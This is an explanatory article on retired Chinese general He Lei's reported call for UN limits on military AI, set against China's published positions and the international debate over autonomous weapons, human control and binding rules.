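# He Lei, retired Chinese general, on the risks of military AI and the need for international rules

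## Who He Lei is and for whom He Lei speaks

He Lei (何雷) is a retired lieutenant general of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party, and a former vice-president of the Academy of Military Science (AMS), the PLA's main research institution for strategy and doctrine. The general regularly attends international security conferences, where foreign reporters often seek a Chinese military view. In September 2024 he called for the United Nations to restrict the use of AI in war. How much his call reveals about China depends on whether it was a private opinion, a government position or something in between.

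Military AI is any AI that armed forces use, from tools for intelligence analysis and planning to weapons that select targets. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Human control is the requirement that people, not software, decide on the use of force, though states disagree on what counts as meeting it. The PLA uses its own term, intelligentised warfare, for war in which AI is central to weapons, command and decisions.

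### A career mostly in research

He Lei enlisted in 1968, moved to the AMS at the end of 1990 and became a major general in July 2009. In July 2013 he became deputy commander of the Lanzhou Military Region, then one of the PLA's regional commands. He Lei returned to the AMS as vice-president in December 2013, became a lieutenant general in July 2014 and remained vice-president until October 2018.

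The later part of He Lei's career is better documented. Singapore's Ministry of Defence names He Lei as the academy's vice-president in *Singapore and China Reaffirm Defence Ties on Sidelines of 16th Shangri-La Dialogue* (2017) and *Inaugural ASEAN-China Maritime Exercise Enhances Confidence and Practical Cooperation* (2018). The date of retirement from active service is less certain. In June 2022, the author's note to He Lei's Global Times article, *Practices and results of China's military diplomacy in the new era* (2022), still listed a seat in the National People's Congress, China's legislature. By September 2024, a China Daily report, *PLA wants to join hands with US for better bilateral ties* (Zhao, 2024), described the general as retired.

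The AMS works on technology as well as doctrine. Its own introduction, 军事科学院 (2021), describes it as the highest research body in the PLA, responsible for military theory, defence technology and the organisation of military research. It advises the Party leadership and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Its work covers strategy, information systems, weapons technology, military medicine and chemical defence, and it says it is at or near the top in China in several fields, including big data. More recently, its researchers have worked with language models. As a former vice-president of the AMS, He Lei has probably heard informed people discuss military technology. But nothing in the general's published career points to technical work, and He Lei's known subjects are strategy, law and diplomacy.

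### The two forums

Most of He Lei's remarks to foreigners come from two conferences. China is a guest at one and the host of the other.

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a think tank based in Britain, holds the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore every year. Ministers and delegates from more than 50 countries attend. The IISS sets the agenda, speakers take questions from the floor, and Chinese officers share panels with foreign commanders. The transcript of one 2025 session, IISS's *Cooperative Maritime Security in the Asia-Pacific* (2025), lists a vice-president of the PLA's National Defence University beside Britain's chief of the defence staff and the commandant of Japan's coast guard.

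PLA officers have mixed feelings about the event. Janes (2022) reported that Senior Colonel Zhao Xiaozhuo, a fellow of the AMS, called it "dominated by the United States and its allies" at the 2022 meeting. Two years later, a speaker quoted by China Daily valued it as a major platform for the Chinese military to state its positions and improve its image. These views are compatible, and together they explain why Beijing keeps sending people but varies their rank.

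The China Association for Military Science and the China Institute for International Strategic Studies host the Xiangshan Forum in Beijing. Singapore's defence minister thanked both by name in *Speech by Minister for Defence at 12th Xiangshan Forum Second Plenary* (2025). The forum began in 2006 as an exchange between defence think tanks, in a room for a few dozen people, according to 裴 (2026) in *拓宽对话平台 广聚安全共识*, an article in the PLA's newspaper. It is now a "track 1.5" event, where officials and scholars meet. Feng and Li (2026), in *Beijing Xiangshan Forum opens with calls for consensus, common security*, put attendance in September 2026 at about 2,000. That included nearly 100 official delegations, according to China Daily's *13th Beijing Xiangshan Forum welcomes nearly 100 delegations* (2026).

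The forum's stated purpose is dialogue among equals. 裴 adds that Western theory has long shaped how people discuss international security, and that the forum is also meant to give more room to small and developing countries. Its agenda includes military uses of AI.

In June 2017 He Lei was secretary-general of the forum's secretariat and vice-president of the AMS. At a meeting in Singapore that month, he invited Singapore's defence minister to the 2018 forum, on the same day that Beijing cancelled the 2017 one.

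### Appearances by year and role

| Date | Occasion | He Lei's role |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Shangri-La Dialogue | Head of the Chinese delegation |
| June 2018 | Shangri-La Dialogue | Head of the Chinese delegation |
| January 2021 | Interview in the PLA press | Expert on the revised National Defence Law |
| June 2022 | Shangri-La Dialogue | Delegate under Defence Minister Wei Fenghe |
| November 2022 | Interview in the PLA press | Expert on the Party's national security policy |
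| June 2023 | Shangri-La Dialogue | Delegate under Defence Minister Li Shangfu |
| October 2023 | Xiangshan Forum | Participant, interviewed by state television |
| September 2024 | Xiangshan Forum | Session speaker and source for reporters |
| September 2025 | State television | Commentator on a military parade |

He Lei led the Chinese delegations to the Shangri-La Dialogue in both 2017 and 2018. Zhang (2018), in *PLA general to lead delegation at 2018 Shangri-La Dialogue*, reported the Chinese defence ministry's announcement for 2018 and noted that He Lei had also led the previous year's delegation. Singapore's government independently recorded He Lei as the 2017 leader, and reporters in the hall in 2018 identified He Lei as head of delegation.

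Foreign analysts read the choice of He Lei as a snub. From 2013 to 2016 a more senior general, at the level of a deputy chief, had led the Chinese side. Pham (2017), in *After the Shangri-La Dialogue*, described the replacement as a low-ranking figure "with no formal government position" and argued that China had ceded the forum to Washington. Mark Valencia, a scholar at a Chinese institute for South China Sea studies, replied under the article that Beijing had no reason to send anyone more senior to a forum it considered hostile. Pham's description understates the standing of He Lei, a serving lieutenant general whom Singapore's defence minister received. But both writers agree that China chose a delegate of his rank deliberately, so He Lei was speaking officially for the PLA in 2017 and 2018.

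He Lei's later roles are less formal. According to Chan, in *As tensions rise, China's delegates are likely to keep a low profile*, the defence minister led a delegation of more than 50 in 2022 that included about a dozen active senior officers as well as retired officials and diplomats. He Lei was a member. In China, the PLA press has used him to explain decisions already taken. In 中国军网 (2021), he set out four principles behind the new defence law, starting with Party leadership. In 潘 (2022), *坚决维护国家安全和社会稳定*, he discussed what the Party had achieved in national security since 2012.

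### Usual subjects and tone

He Lei talks mainly about the United States, Taiwan and the South China Sea. His tone ranges from cordial to threatening, sometimes within a single conversation.

The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, wanted to meet the Chinese defence minister, Li Shangfu, in Singapore in June 2023, but China declined. He Lei gave the press the fullest account of why. As the South China Morning Post reported in *Chinese, US defence chiefs are in Singapore for Shangri-La Dialogue*, he said that the PLA had "formally rejected" the request on 29 May, and that this was probably the first time China had used the word "reject" in its military diplomacy with the United States. A key reason was the sanctions that Washington had placed on Li in 2018 over purchases of Russian fighter jets and missile equipment. The sanctions did not legally prevent a meeting, but He Lei argued that they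 targeted the PLA as a whole, not only Li, so the Chinese side should decide when to talk.

Two days later He Lei explained the minister's speech, in which Li had criticised the United States without naming it. South China Morning Post's *Shangri-La Dialogue* quotes He Lei as saying that naming or not naming someone is "an art". The omission was meant to keep a later meeting possible.

On 12 September 2024, He Lei spoke about the South China Sea on the sidelines of the Xiangshan Forum. China claims nearly all of the sea, although an international tribunal has found no legal basis for the claim. AFP's *China will 'crush' foreign encroachment in South China Sea* (2024) reports that he hoped for "a sea of peace", but warned that if the United States pushed other countries to the front line, or came to the front line itself, the PLA would "resolutely crush any foreign hostile encroachment". Zhao's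 report of his remarks that day emphasises his wish for the two militaries to be friends and partners. AFP also included the friendly remarks, but lower in its article. Reading only one of the two reports would give a wrong impression of He Lei.

The speech of 13 September, in a session on how China and the United States should get along, was the most polished of the three. Global Times' *China, US must strengthen risk management* (2024) reports that He Lei compared fair competition to a race in which each runner keeps to a separate track, as opposed to a boxing match. The general said unmanaged disagreements could lead to conflict or even war. In this speech, "risk management" mainly means that China's core interests, such as Taiwan and the South and East China Seas, "must not be violated", rather than hotlines or rules for encounters at sea. This definition makes Washington responsible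 for most of the risk management.

He Lei had expressed such views before 2024. Inquirer's *China's weapons in Spratlys 'a symbol of sovereignty'* reports that at the 2018 Dialogue he defended Chinese weapons on disputed islands as "a symbol of Chinese sovereignty". That November, a month after his vice-presidency ended, he said he hoped the next generation would not go grey waiting for unification with Taiwan.

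### What a retired officer's remarks can show

Zhao's report says He Lei "often speaks for China at international conferences". Both the phrase and He Lei's position are vague. He Lei now holds no post with the authority to announce policy or commit the government to it, but has travelled in official delegations since leaving the AMS. CGTN's October 2023 interview, *Beijing Xiangshan Forum*, described the general as "an expert representative of the Chinese military".

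Other retired officers play similar roles. Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general who also worked at the AMS, is now senior consultant to the Xiangshan secretariat, according to *YAO Yunzhu* (2025) from Peking University's IISS. Zhou Bo had attended ten Shangri-La Dialogues by 2024, seven of them with the PLA delegation.

He Lei's own account of the job, in the 2022 Global Times article, suggests that people in his position are no more candid than ministers, even though they have less to lose. The article says that every member of that year's delegation had been an advocate who spread China's positions, a fighter who rebutted accusations "with no mercy", and a courteous ambassador, all under the "absolute leadership of the Party". In practice the fighting could be mild. Taiwan's defence research institute, INDSR, observed that He Lei's question to Japan's prime minister that year dwelt on 50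 years of relations between China and Japan and avoided a direct challenge. Speakers like him seem to have freedom over wording and tone, but very little over substance.

The line on Taiwan supports that reading, because it stayed much the same when the people delivering it changed. Wei Fenghe in 2022 and Li Shangfu in 2023 both promised to fight for the island whatever it took. Both later received suspended death sentences, according to ANI's *China reduces its footprint at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026). Their successor, Dong Jun, gave much the same warning in 2024.

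When He Lei repeats a familiar position, the remark is decent evidence of what the PLA wants foreigners to hear. It sometimes also contains facts that an outsider would not have, such as the date of the 2023 refusal. It is poor evidence of what the leadership has decided in private or what the PLA would do in a crisis. Remarks that go further than any published policy are the hardest to interpret. Such a remark could be an attempt to test reactions, a personal view or careless wording, and only a ministry statement, a formal proposal or a vote can settle which.

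He Lei does not always make clear whether he is speaking for himself or for the Chinese military. On 12 September 2024 he began a suggestion to the visiting American official with "I personally suggest", but began the threat over the South China Sea with "We in the Chinese People's Liberation Army". News agencies can add to the confusion. AFP's report called him "a senior Beijing military official" and did not mention that he was retired.

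AI is a small part of this record. It did not come up in the October 2023 interview, which covered Gaza, the South China Sea and American military ties, or in the reports of the "crush" warning and of the next day's speech. A reader can compare any new remark by He Lei on Taiwan or the South China Sea with years of earlier ones. He Lei has said far less about military AI, so the main check on the general's call for UN limits on AI in war is the Chinese government's published positions.

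## What He Lei has said about AI in war

He Lei's only traceable remark on military AI is a call he made in September 2024, known only at second hand. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, reports in one sentence that He Lei wanted the UN to set "restrictions on the application of artificial intelligence (AI) in warfare". Cheung cites a report of 13 September 2024 on Sina Finance, the business section of a large Chinese web portal, but does not quote He Lei or say where he spoke, to whom, or why he wanted the restrictions.

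He Lei may well have said more about AI than this, since talks at closed seminars rarely reach print and interviewers have tended to ask him about other things. At the 2024 Xiangshan Forum, a reporter from Chinese state television began one interview, CGTN's *PLA has firm determination and strong will to protect national sovereignty* (2024), by asking about a dispute over Xianbin Jiao, a reef in the South China Sea, and another by asking about nuclear weapons. He Lei did not raise AI himself, but this is weak evidence about what he thinks of it.

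### The call for UN restrictions

He Lei most likely issued the call at the Xiangshan Forum. Sina Finance published its report on the day he spoke there about China and the United States. But Cheung does not mention the forum, and He Lei could have made the remark elsewhere.

When He Lei called for UN rules, he may have been indirectly explaining why China had stayed out of rules made elsewhere. That same week, on 10 September, Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China had not signed a Seoul summit's declaration that humans, not AI, should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons. The summit was part of Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that governments hold outside the UN. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025)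 also backs a UN role. This reading of He Lei's motive is a guess, and no traceable remark of his mentions Seoul.

It is also unclear what he wanted the UN to restrict. A limit on AI "in warfare" could cover every military use, including logistics, or only autonomous weapons. The word "application" suggests limits on use and not on research or manufacture. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 similarly banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their production or storage, which the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 later banned. If He Lei meant only use, China could support the restriction and keep developing military AI, which would lessen the contradiction Cheung sees between the call and China's own programme.

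All of this relies heavily on an English paraphrase. The Chinese verb matters because 限制 (to limit) would imply stricter demands on states than 规范 (to regulate or standardise).

He Lei, as reported, does not specify how the UN should act. The General Assembly can pass a resolution on AI in war, but it would only be a recommendation. The Security Council can bind every member state, but China and the other four permanent members can each veto its decisions. A treaty binds only the countries that join it. Because He Lei does not choose among these, a non-binding resolution would satisfy his call, and China would give up very little.

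Cheung reports He Lei's call for the UN to act, but no part of an argument for it. A full argument would identify some harm that AI brings to war, explain why states would not avoid that harm on their own, and give some reason to think they would obey a UN rule.

It is also unclear how He Lei would apply such limits to a war he thinks China is right to fight. In Global Times' *If China is forced to resolve the Taiwan question* (2023), he argued that if China had to use force over Taiwan, the war would be legitimate and just. People who believe in a war often resent limits on how to fight it. The laws of war deal with this by binding both sides equally, whoever is in the right, and a restriction on AI would presumably work the same way. In his traceable remarks, He Lei has not said whether it should.

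### Dangers and arms races

No traceable remark by He Lei names a danger specific to AI. The closest is a concern about misjudgment between armed forces. *PLA wants to be 'friend' of US military* (Zhao and Jiang, 2024) reports that on 12 September 2024 he told reporters that the United States had sent a more senior official to the forum than the year before, and that this would help commanders communicate, manage risks and avoid misunderstandings. AI could cause such misjudgment, for example if software misread a radar track, but He Lei does not seem to have made that connection.

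His answer to another question that day suggests why it may not have come naturally. Asked about an unexpected skirmish between China and the United States in the South China Sea, he said it depended on what the United States did. That answer treats a clash as someone's choice, but many worries about military AI concern clashes that start without anyone choosing them.

He Lei has not warned of an AI arms race in any traceable remark either, and what he says about China's own forces would make such a warning harder for him to argue. In CGTN's *Lt. Gen. He Lei* (2025), he discussed that month's military parade in Beijing and stressed that the ultimate purpose of developing the armed forces is to safeguard peace. Governments on both sides of an arms race usually see their own build-up as defensive and the other's as a threat, so both keep building. A case for mutual limits has to start by admitting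 that one's own weapons may frighten others, and He Lei did not acknowledge this in his comment on the parade.

### Nuclear weapons and human control

The transcript of CGTN's *China firmly opposes nuclear war and nuclear proliferation*, an interview at the September 2024 forum, shows He Lei's reasoning on nuclear weapons. The reporter noted that China had proposed a no-first-use initiative in July and asked what he thought of the nuclear threat. No first use is a pledge not to use nuclear weapons unless attacked with them first.

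He Lei answered that China opposes nuclear war and proliferation because they bring long-term disasters to mankind. He added that China "has never been afraid of nuclear war", and that it built its nuclear weapons to defend the country, break the nuclear monopoly and be able to strike back. As evidence of China's restraint, he said that the AMS works on military language and that the only term for the actions of China's nuclear forces is "nuclear counterattack", not "nuclear attack".

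The terms in military manuals are some evidence of plans, since officers train for the operations the manuals name. But political leaders decide whether to fire, whatever term the manuals use. The word "counterattack" also does not specify what counts as an attack. It could be a nuclear explosion on Chinese soil, a warning that missiles are on the way, or a conventional strike on China's nuclear forces. A no-first-use pledge would rule out a nuclear response to a conventional strike. He Lei did not address this. He also did not discuss the July initiative or urge other nuclear powers to accept it, although the question gave him a chance to do both.

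His point about monopoly is hard to reconcile with his opposition to proliferation. If breaking a monopoly justified China's bomb, a country without a bomb could use the same argument today. The argument would also be a problem for AI, because it would favour catching up with the leading country over accepting limits. He Lei has not applied it to AI, and he might have good reasons not to. For the nuclear threat he relied on China's ability to retaliate and on its own restraint, while for AI in war he turned to the UN.

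AI does not come up in the interview, and no statement by He Lei on AI in nuclear command or on human control of other weapons can be traced. His remarks about counterattack do not show his view on human control, because no first use limits when a country may launch, not who or what makes the decision. A computer that fired automatically after a nuclear strike on China would comply with no first use even though no human made the decision. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement is not evidence of He Lei's view.

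### Arguments from others at the AMS

Other people from the AMS have given the kind of reasons that He Lei's call lacks. At the 2019 Xiangshan Forum, retired major general Yao Yunzhu argued that AI could make war both less deadly and more likely. Huang, in *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing asks whether military AI will make war more acceptable*, quotes Yao as saying that replacing people with robots "might make it more acceptable as it can prevent human casualties", but that it "also makes war easier".

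Yao left the middle of the argument unstated, but it is easy to fill in. A government that sends machines instead of soldiers loses fewer of its own people. Soldiers' deaths help turn the public against a war, so with fewer deaths the government loses less support. If governments expect to lose less support, they will be readier to start wars. Using machines would then save soldiers' lives in each war but might lead to more wars.

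Whether more people would die overall depends on how much deaths per war fall and how much more often wars start. If machines halved the deaths in an average war, total deaths would rise only once wars became more than twice as frequent. Yao gave no figures, and reliable ones would be hard to find. If only one side has the machines, its enemy's soldiers and nearby civilians may be no safer than before, even though the war is easier to start. The argument is therefore most worrying for countries that cannot afford such weapons. Delegates at the same forum also warned that AI was widening the technological gap between nations.

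One objection is that the expense of a war and the risk of retaliation or defeat also deter governments, and between nuclear powers these probably matter more than casualties. Yao's argument seems strongest for a powerful country considering a small war against a weak one.

This argument gives some support to international limits. No government will want to give up machines that protect its soldiers while its rivals keep theirs, so any restraint would have to be mutual. However, a rule requiring human control would mostly fail to address the problem, because the pilot of a remotely operated drone can make every decision to fire while hundreds of miles from danger. To make war as dangerous for their own side as before, states would have to limit how far machines replace soldiers. That means agreeing to put more of their own people at risk, which few seem likely to do.

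At the same forum, Lora Saalman of the EastWest Institute, a think tank, described the problem as an arms race and warned that the race to develop AI, especially for weapons, could destabilise the global order. Yao did not describe it that way in the remarks that Huang quotes.

Yao worried about machines that work, but a more recent argument from the AMS is about the dangers when they fail. In *推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障*, an article in the PLA's newspaper ahead of the 2026 forum, Xie Siqiang (谢思强, 2026) warns that biased data may magnify strategic misjudgments and that autonomous systems may escalate a conflict if they get out of control. Xie wants humans to keep control of the technology and the UN to be the main channel for making rules, with countries at every stage of development taking part as equals. The article does not mention He Lei and came out two years after his call, so his reasons may have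 been different.

Of Xie's two dangers, malfunctions that endanger other countries make a better case for UN rules than biased data does. An army can do a lot about biased data by itself. It can test its systems and have people check their recommendations, and it has good reason to, because biased data would mislead its own commanders. But if an unmanned boat fires on a foreign ship by mistake, both countries are in danger, and the foreign navy could not have prevented it by taking more care with its own boats. An agreement on where such boats may operate, or on whom to call when one malfunctions, would help both countries.

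But Xie does not explain how anyone would check that states were following the rules. Checking software is harder than checking missiles, which inspectors can count. Two drones that look identical may run different programs, and their owner can change the programs after an inspection. Rules about where a drone may fly are easier to monitor than rules about how it chooses a target, so how strong the case for UN restrictions is depends partly on which kind of rule He Lei had in mind.

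Xie also cites foreign guests at earlier forums who were more specific than He Lei appears to have been. Lampros Stergioulas, a UNESCO expert, compared the possible threat from militarised AI to that from nuclear weapons and wanted international agreements and transparent governance. Gilles Carbonnier, vice-president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, asked for a binding international mechanism to keep lethal autonomous weapons under effective human control. In Cheung's report, He Lei does not specify which weapons the rules should cover, what standard they should set or whether they should be binding.

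## The rules China proposes and where other governments differ

The Chinese government has published answers to some of the questions He Lei left open. Since 2021 it has proposed general principles for every military use of AI and a ban on a small class of autonomous weapons.

Two UN bodies deal with military AI. Autonomous weapons fall under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Other military AI, such as software for intelligence analysis, goes to the General Assembly, which asked governments for their views on it in 2024. The Secretary-General summarised the replies in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025). Governments worried about less time for decisions, too much trust in machines and a widening technological gap between states.

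### China's position since 2021

In December 2021 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented a position paper on military AI to a CCW conference. According to SCMP's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*, Li asked countries, "especially great powers", to show restraint in developing AI weapons and opposed the use of AI to seek "absolute military superiority". China's Global AI Governance Initiative, launched in 2023, is mostly about civilian AI, but in it China also asks all countries to research, develop and use military AI prudently and responsibly.

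China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave the fullest version in its 2025 submission to the UN, which rests on five principles:

- Prudence: countries may strengthen their legitimate defences, but should not seek absolute military advantage through AI.
- People first: humans always bear final responsibility, and "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control.
- AI for good: military AI should help keep the peace, comply with international humanitarian law (the law of war) and reduce harm to civilians.
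- Agile governance: governments should assess risks early, train their people and limit the spread of dangerous technology without holding back innovation.
- Multilateralism: the UN should play its part, and any framework should rest on broad participation.

Almost any government could sign this list, because the ministry does not define "legitimate", "absolute" or "relevant". Giving up absolute advantage is also easier for a country that is trying to catch up than for the one that is ahead. As next steps, the ministry suggests testing AI systems according to their risk and wants each country to write its own laws "based on their national conditions". This is close to the American position. The United States largely favours leaving controls to individual states, according to a Guardian article that Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarises.

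China's criticism of the United States became more pointed in 2026. In March, the US Defense Department reportedly demanded unrestricted access to American companies' AI. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* quotes the response of Chinese defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin, who objected to "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions" and to "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". He also warned that the world of the film *The Terminator* could come true. The first objection goes beyond autonomous weapons, because AI can also influence decisions that humans make. For example, a rule about human control of weapons would usually allow software to recommend a target if an officer approves it. Jiang did not explain how much influence is excessive.

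China's current disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting on 15 June 2026 that relevant weapon systems should remain under human control "at all times". Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) reports that Shen also called military AI an irreversible trend. China is asking for rules on how armies use AI and does not expect armies to stop using it.

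Defence Minister Dong Jun was much less specific at the Xiangshan Forum that September. Dong wanted more dialogue as rivalries over AI and outer space grow, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026). Dong also warned about emerging risks spreading into security, according to Sputnik's *中國防長出席2026年香山論壇* (2026). None of the six priorities Feng and Li list from the speech is a rule for AI.

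### Which weapons China would ban

China's most concrete proposal is in a working paper that it gave to the CCW's expert group in July 2022. China would ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It listed five features of an unacceptable weapon:

- It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
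- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its own abilities beyond what people expected.

The ban appears to cover only weapons that have all five features. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, as long as people can suspend it at any time and it complies with the law of war.

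Suppose an army sends a drone to patrol a road for half an hour. The drone searches for armoured vehicles, selects targets and attacks them without human approval, but its operator can call it back.

| Feature of an unacceptable weapon | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes |
| No human control throughout | Arguably not, since the operator can intervene |
| Impossible to stop | No |
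| Kills regardless of target | No, it looks for armoured vehicles |
| Learns and expands its abilities | No, if the army fixes the software before launch |

The drone is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, but China's ban would not cover it. It would probably stay outside the ban even if the enemy jammed its radio and the operator could no longer recall it, because it would still attack only vehicles and would not learn. Even with a working radio, few operators could recall the drone in time if it strikes three seconds after finding a target.

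Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, because it would endanger their own troops and indiscriminate attacks are already illegal. So China, or any other military power, would give up very little by accepting the ban.

The main argument for China's narrow ban is that the major powers are more likely to accept it than a broad one. The CCW's protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently is a precedent. 朱荣生, 乔光宇 and 苏适 (2023), in *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治*, treat that protocol as a success for moral pressure over power politics, but point out that it does not stop armies from using powerful lasers against satellites. Under a ban as narrow as China's, nearly all the protection would have to come from regulating acceptable weapons, for which China has offered mostly general principles.

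The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, also wants to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC's *A humanitarian perspective on military AI* notes the parallel with China's approach. But the ICRC would ban any autonomous weapon that targets people directly, and any whose behaviour is unpredictable, such as one controlled by machine learning. It would therefore ban the drone if it hunted soldiers instead of vehicles, and might ban it in either case if it relied on machine learning to recognise its targets. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also wants to prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

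The proposal to ban some weapons and regulate others has a good chance of remaining part of the UN talks. Sputnik's *各國同意兩年內制定監管致命自主武器協議* (2026) reports that the president of the CCW's November 2026 conference expects the next round to work out which weapons the law of war forbids and which ones states may keep under regulation. Agreeing on which weapons belong in each group will be the hard part.

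### What human control requires

朱荣生 and colleagues, who interviewed delegates and observed the CCW's expert meetings, describe two opposing camps on human control.

The United States and several allies long preferred the phrase "human judgement". In a 2018 paper, the United States argued that no fixed level of judgement suits every situation, and cited the Phalanx gun, the Aegis system and Patriot missiles, which help people intercept incoming fire. This argument is strongest for defence. If a missile will hit a ship in seconds, an officer has no time to approve each shot, and requiring approval could get the crew killed. The officer instead uses judgement to decide when and where to switch the system on.

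Thirteen developing countries, including Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria, want a treaty that would require autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable and explainable, and forbid them from targeting people. Some developing countries hold that nobody should give a machine the power to kill, however well it works. The Palestinian delegation also feared that rich countries would develop these weapons and test them on others. A Russian general said in 2017 that Russia had tested more than 200 weapons in Syria.

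朱荣生 and colleagues think self-interest explains part of the split. Rich countries with few recruits and expensive soldiers have good reason to want machines, while countries that cannot build them have good reason to want limits.

China does not fit either camp well. Shen's phrase "at all times" would rule out the drone in the example if it meant that a person must approve every attack. But China's 2022 paper would allow that drone because its operator can stop it. The two positions are consistent only if human control means being able to stop a weapon rather than having to approve each target, and many autonomous weapons could meet that standard.

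### Binding law or voluntary rules

Governments had a chance to start negotiating a treaty at the CCW's conference in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed doing so, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that on the first day, Russia objected to the agenda and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

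The treaty's supporters made concessions all week. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a plan to "negotiate" a protocol became a plan to "elaborate" an instrument, with no reference to prohibitions or restrictions. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but other reports describe the same result. Government experts will report in 2028, and whatever they produce may not be binding.

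Opponents of a treaty reasonably argue that the law of war already applies to every weapon and that governments can revise guidelines as the technology changes. A treaty that defines the banned weapons poorly might prohibit useful defences and fail to cover the next dangerous weapon. Several states also told the UN that AI could make attacks more accurate and so reduce civilian deaths.

Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law relies on human judgement, and that it may be hard to hold anyone responsible when a machine chooses the wrong target. Guidelines do little to restrain a government that does not want to be restrained, and a treaty is a better way to make restraint mutual than separate promises. The matter is somewhat urgent, since Brazil's delegate said in Geneva that these weapons were already in use.

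China seems closer than the United States to the supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites a Guardian report that China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. EU diplomats named the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel as resisting binding rules alongside Russia, but did not name China.

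But China gave up little by expressing this willingness. Because Russia blocked the negotiations, China never had to accept a text that would limit its own forces, and a protocol based on its 2022 definition would ban almost no weapons that China is likely to want. China may still be sincere, but a better test would be whether it accepts a ban on weapons that armies want.

### The UN or smaller coalitions

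The REAIM summits offer another route, outside the UN. China endorsed the general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but did not back the more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) says foreign media "hyped" the refusal, which about 30 governments shared. It quotes Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning on China's five principles, but Mao gives no reason for the refusal.

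China's preference for the UN and the blueprint's passage on nuclear weapons are both plausible reasons why China did not endorse the blueprint. The passage called for human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, a phrase that Britain, France and the United States had used in a joint paper in 2022. China may have disliked adopting its rivals' wording. It may also have thought the wording too broad, since "informing" could cover the AI that processes warnings of an attack. China probably did not object to the basic principle, because Xi Jinping accepted a narrower version two months later.

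Support for REAIM has since shrunk. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 governments at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, endorsed its declaration. They included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. China again declined to endorse, and so did the United States, which had backed the Seoul document. China's decision therefore no longer looks like a simple refusal to join an American project.

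Smaller groups can act without waiting for Russia. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaty that banned cluster munitions, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate such treaties within 15 months. But China, Russia and the United States never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and a ban on autonomous weapons without them would leave out some of the countries most able to build such weapons.

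UN talks include those countries and give a say to states that military AI might be used against. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, each member also has a veto. China wants a framework with "broad participation and extensive consensus", which could delay rules indefinitely, though it sounds fair.

Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, has said that a global convention on military AI is unrealistic for now. Yang reports in *'Machine warfare is coming'* that Geiss suggested a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds that scientists would define, and wanted China and the United States to discuss it. At the same event in Beijing, the retired PLA officer Zhou Bo argued that the two countries should lead in making the rules. His position is hard to reconcile with China's official emphasis on equal participation, and shows that retired officers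 sometimes depart from the official line.

### The Xi-Biden statement on nuclear weapons

The November 2024 statement by Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, puts the final decision to use nuclear weapons under human control and covers little else. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, calls it encouraging but nonbinding. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he worries more about the AI that shapes what leaders know before they decide.

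For example, software might misread sensor data and report incoming missiles. A president with minutes to respond might trust the report and order a launch, partly because people under pressure tend to trust machines too much. A human would have made the decision, as the statement requires, but a machine's mistake would have led to it. The statement does not address AI in warning systems, intelligence or planning. It has no means of checking compliance and does not commit the other nuclear powers.

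Neither government appears to have withdrawn the statement, and Donald Trump's government has taken a similar position. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent is quoted as saying that advanced AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

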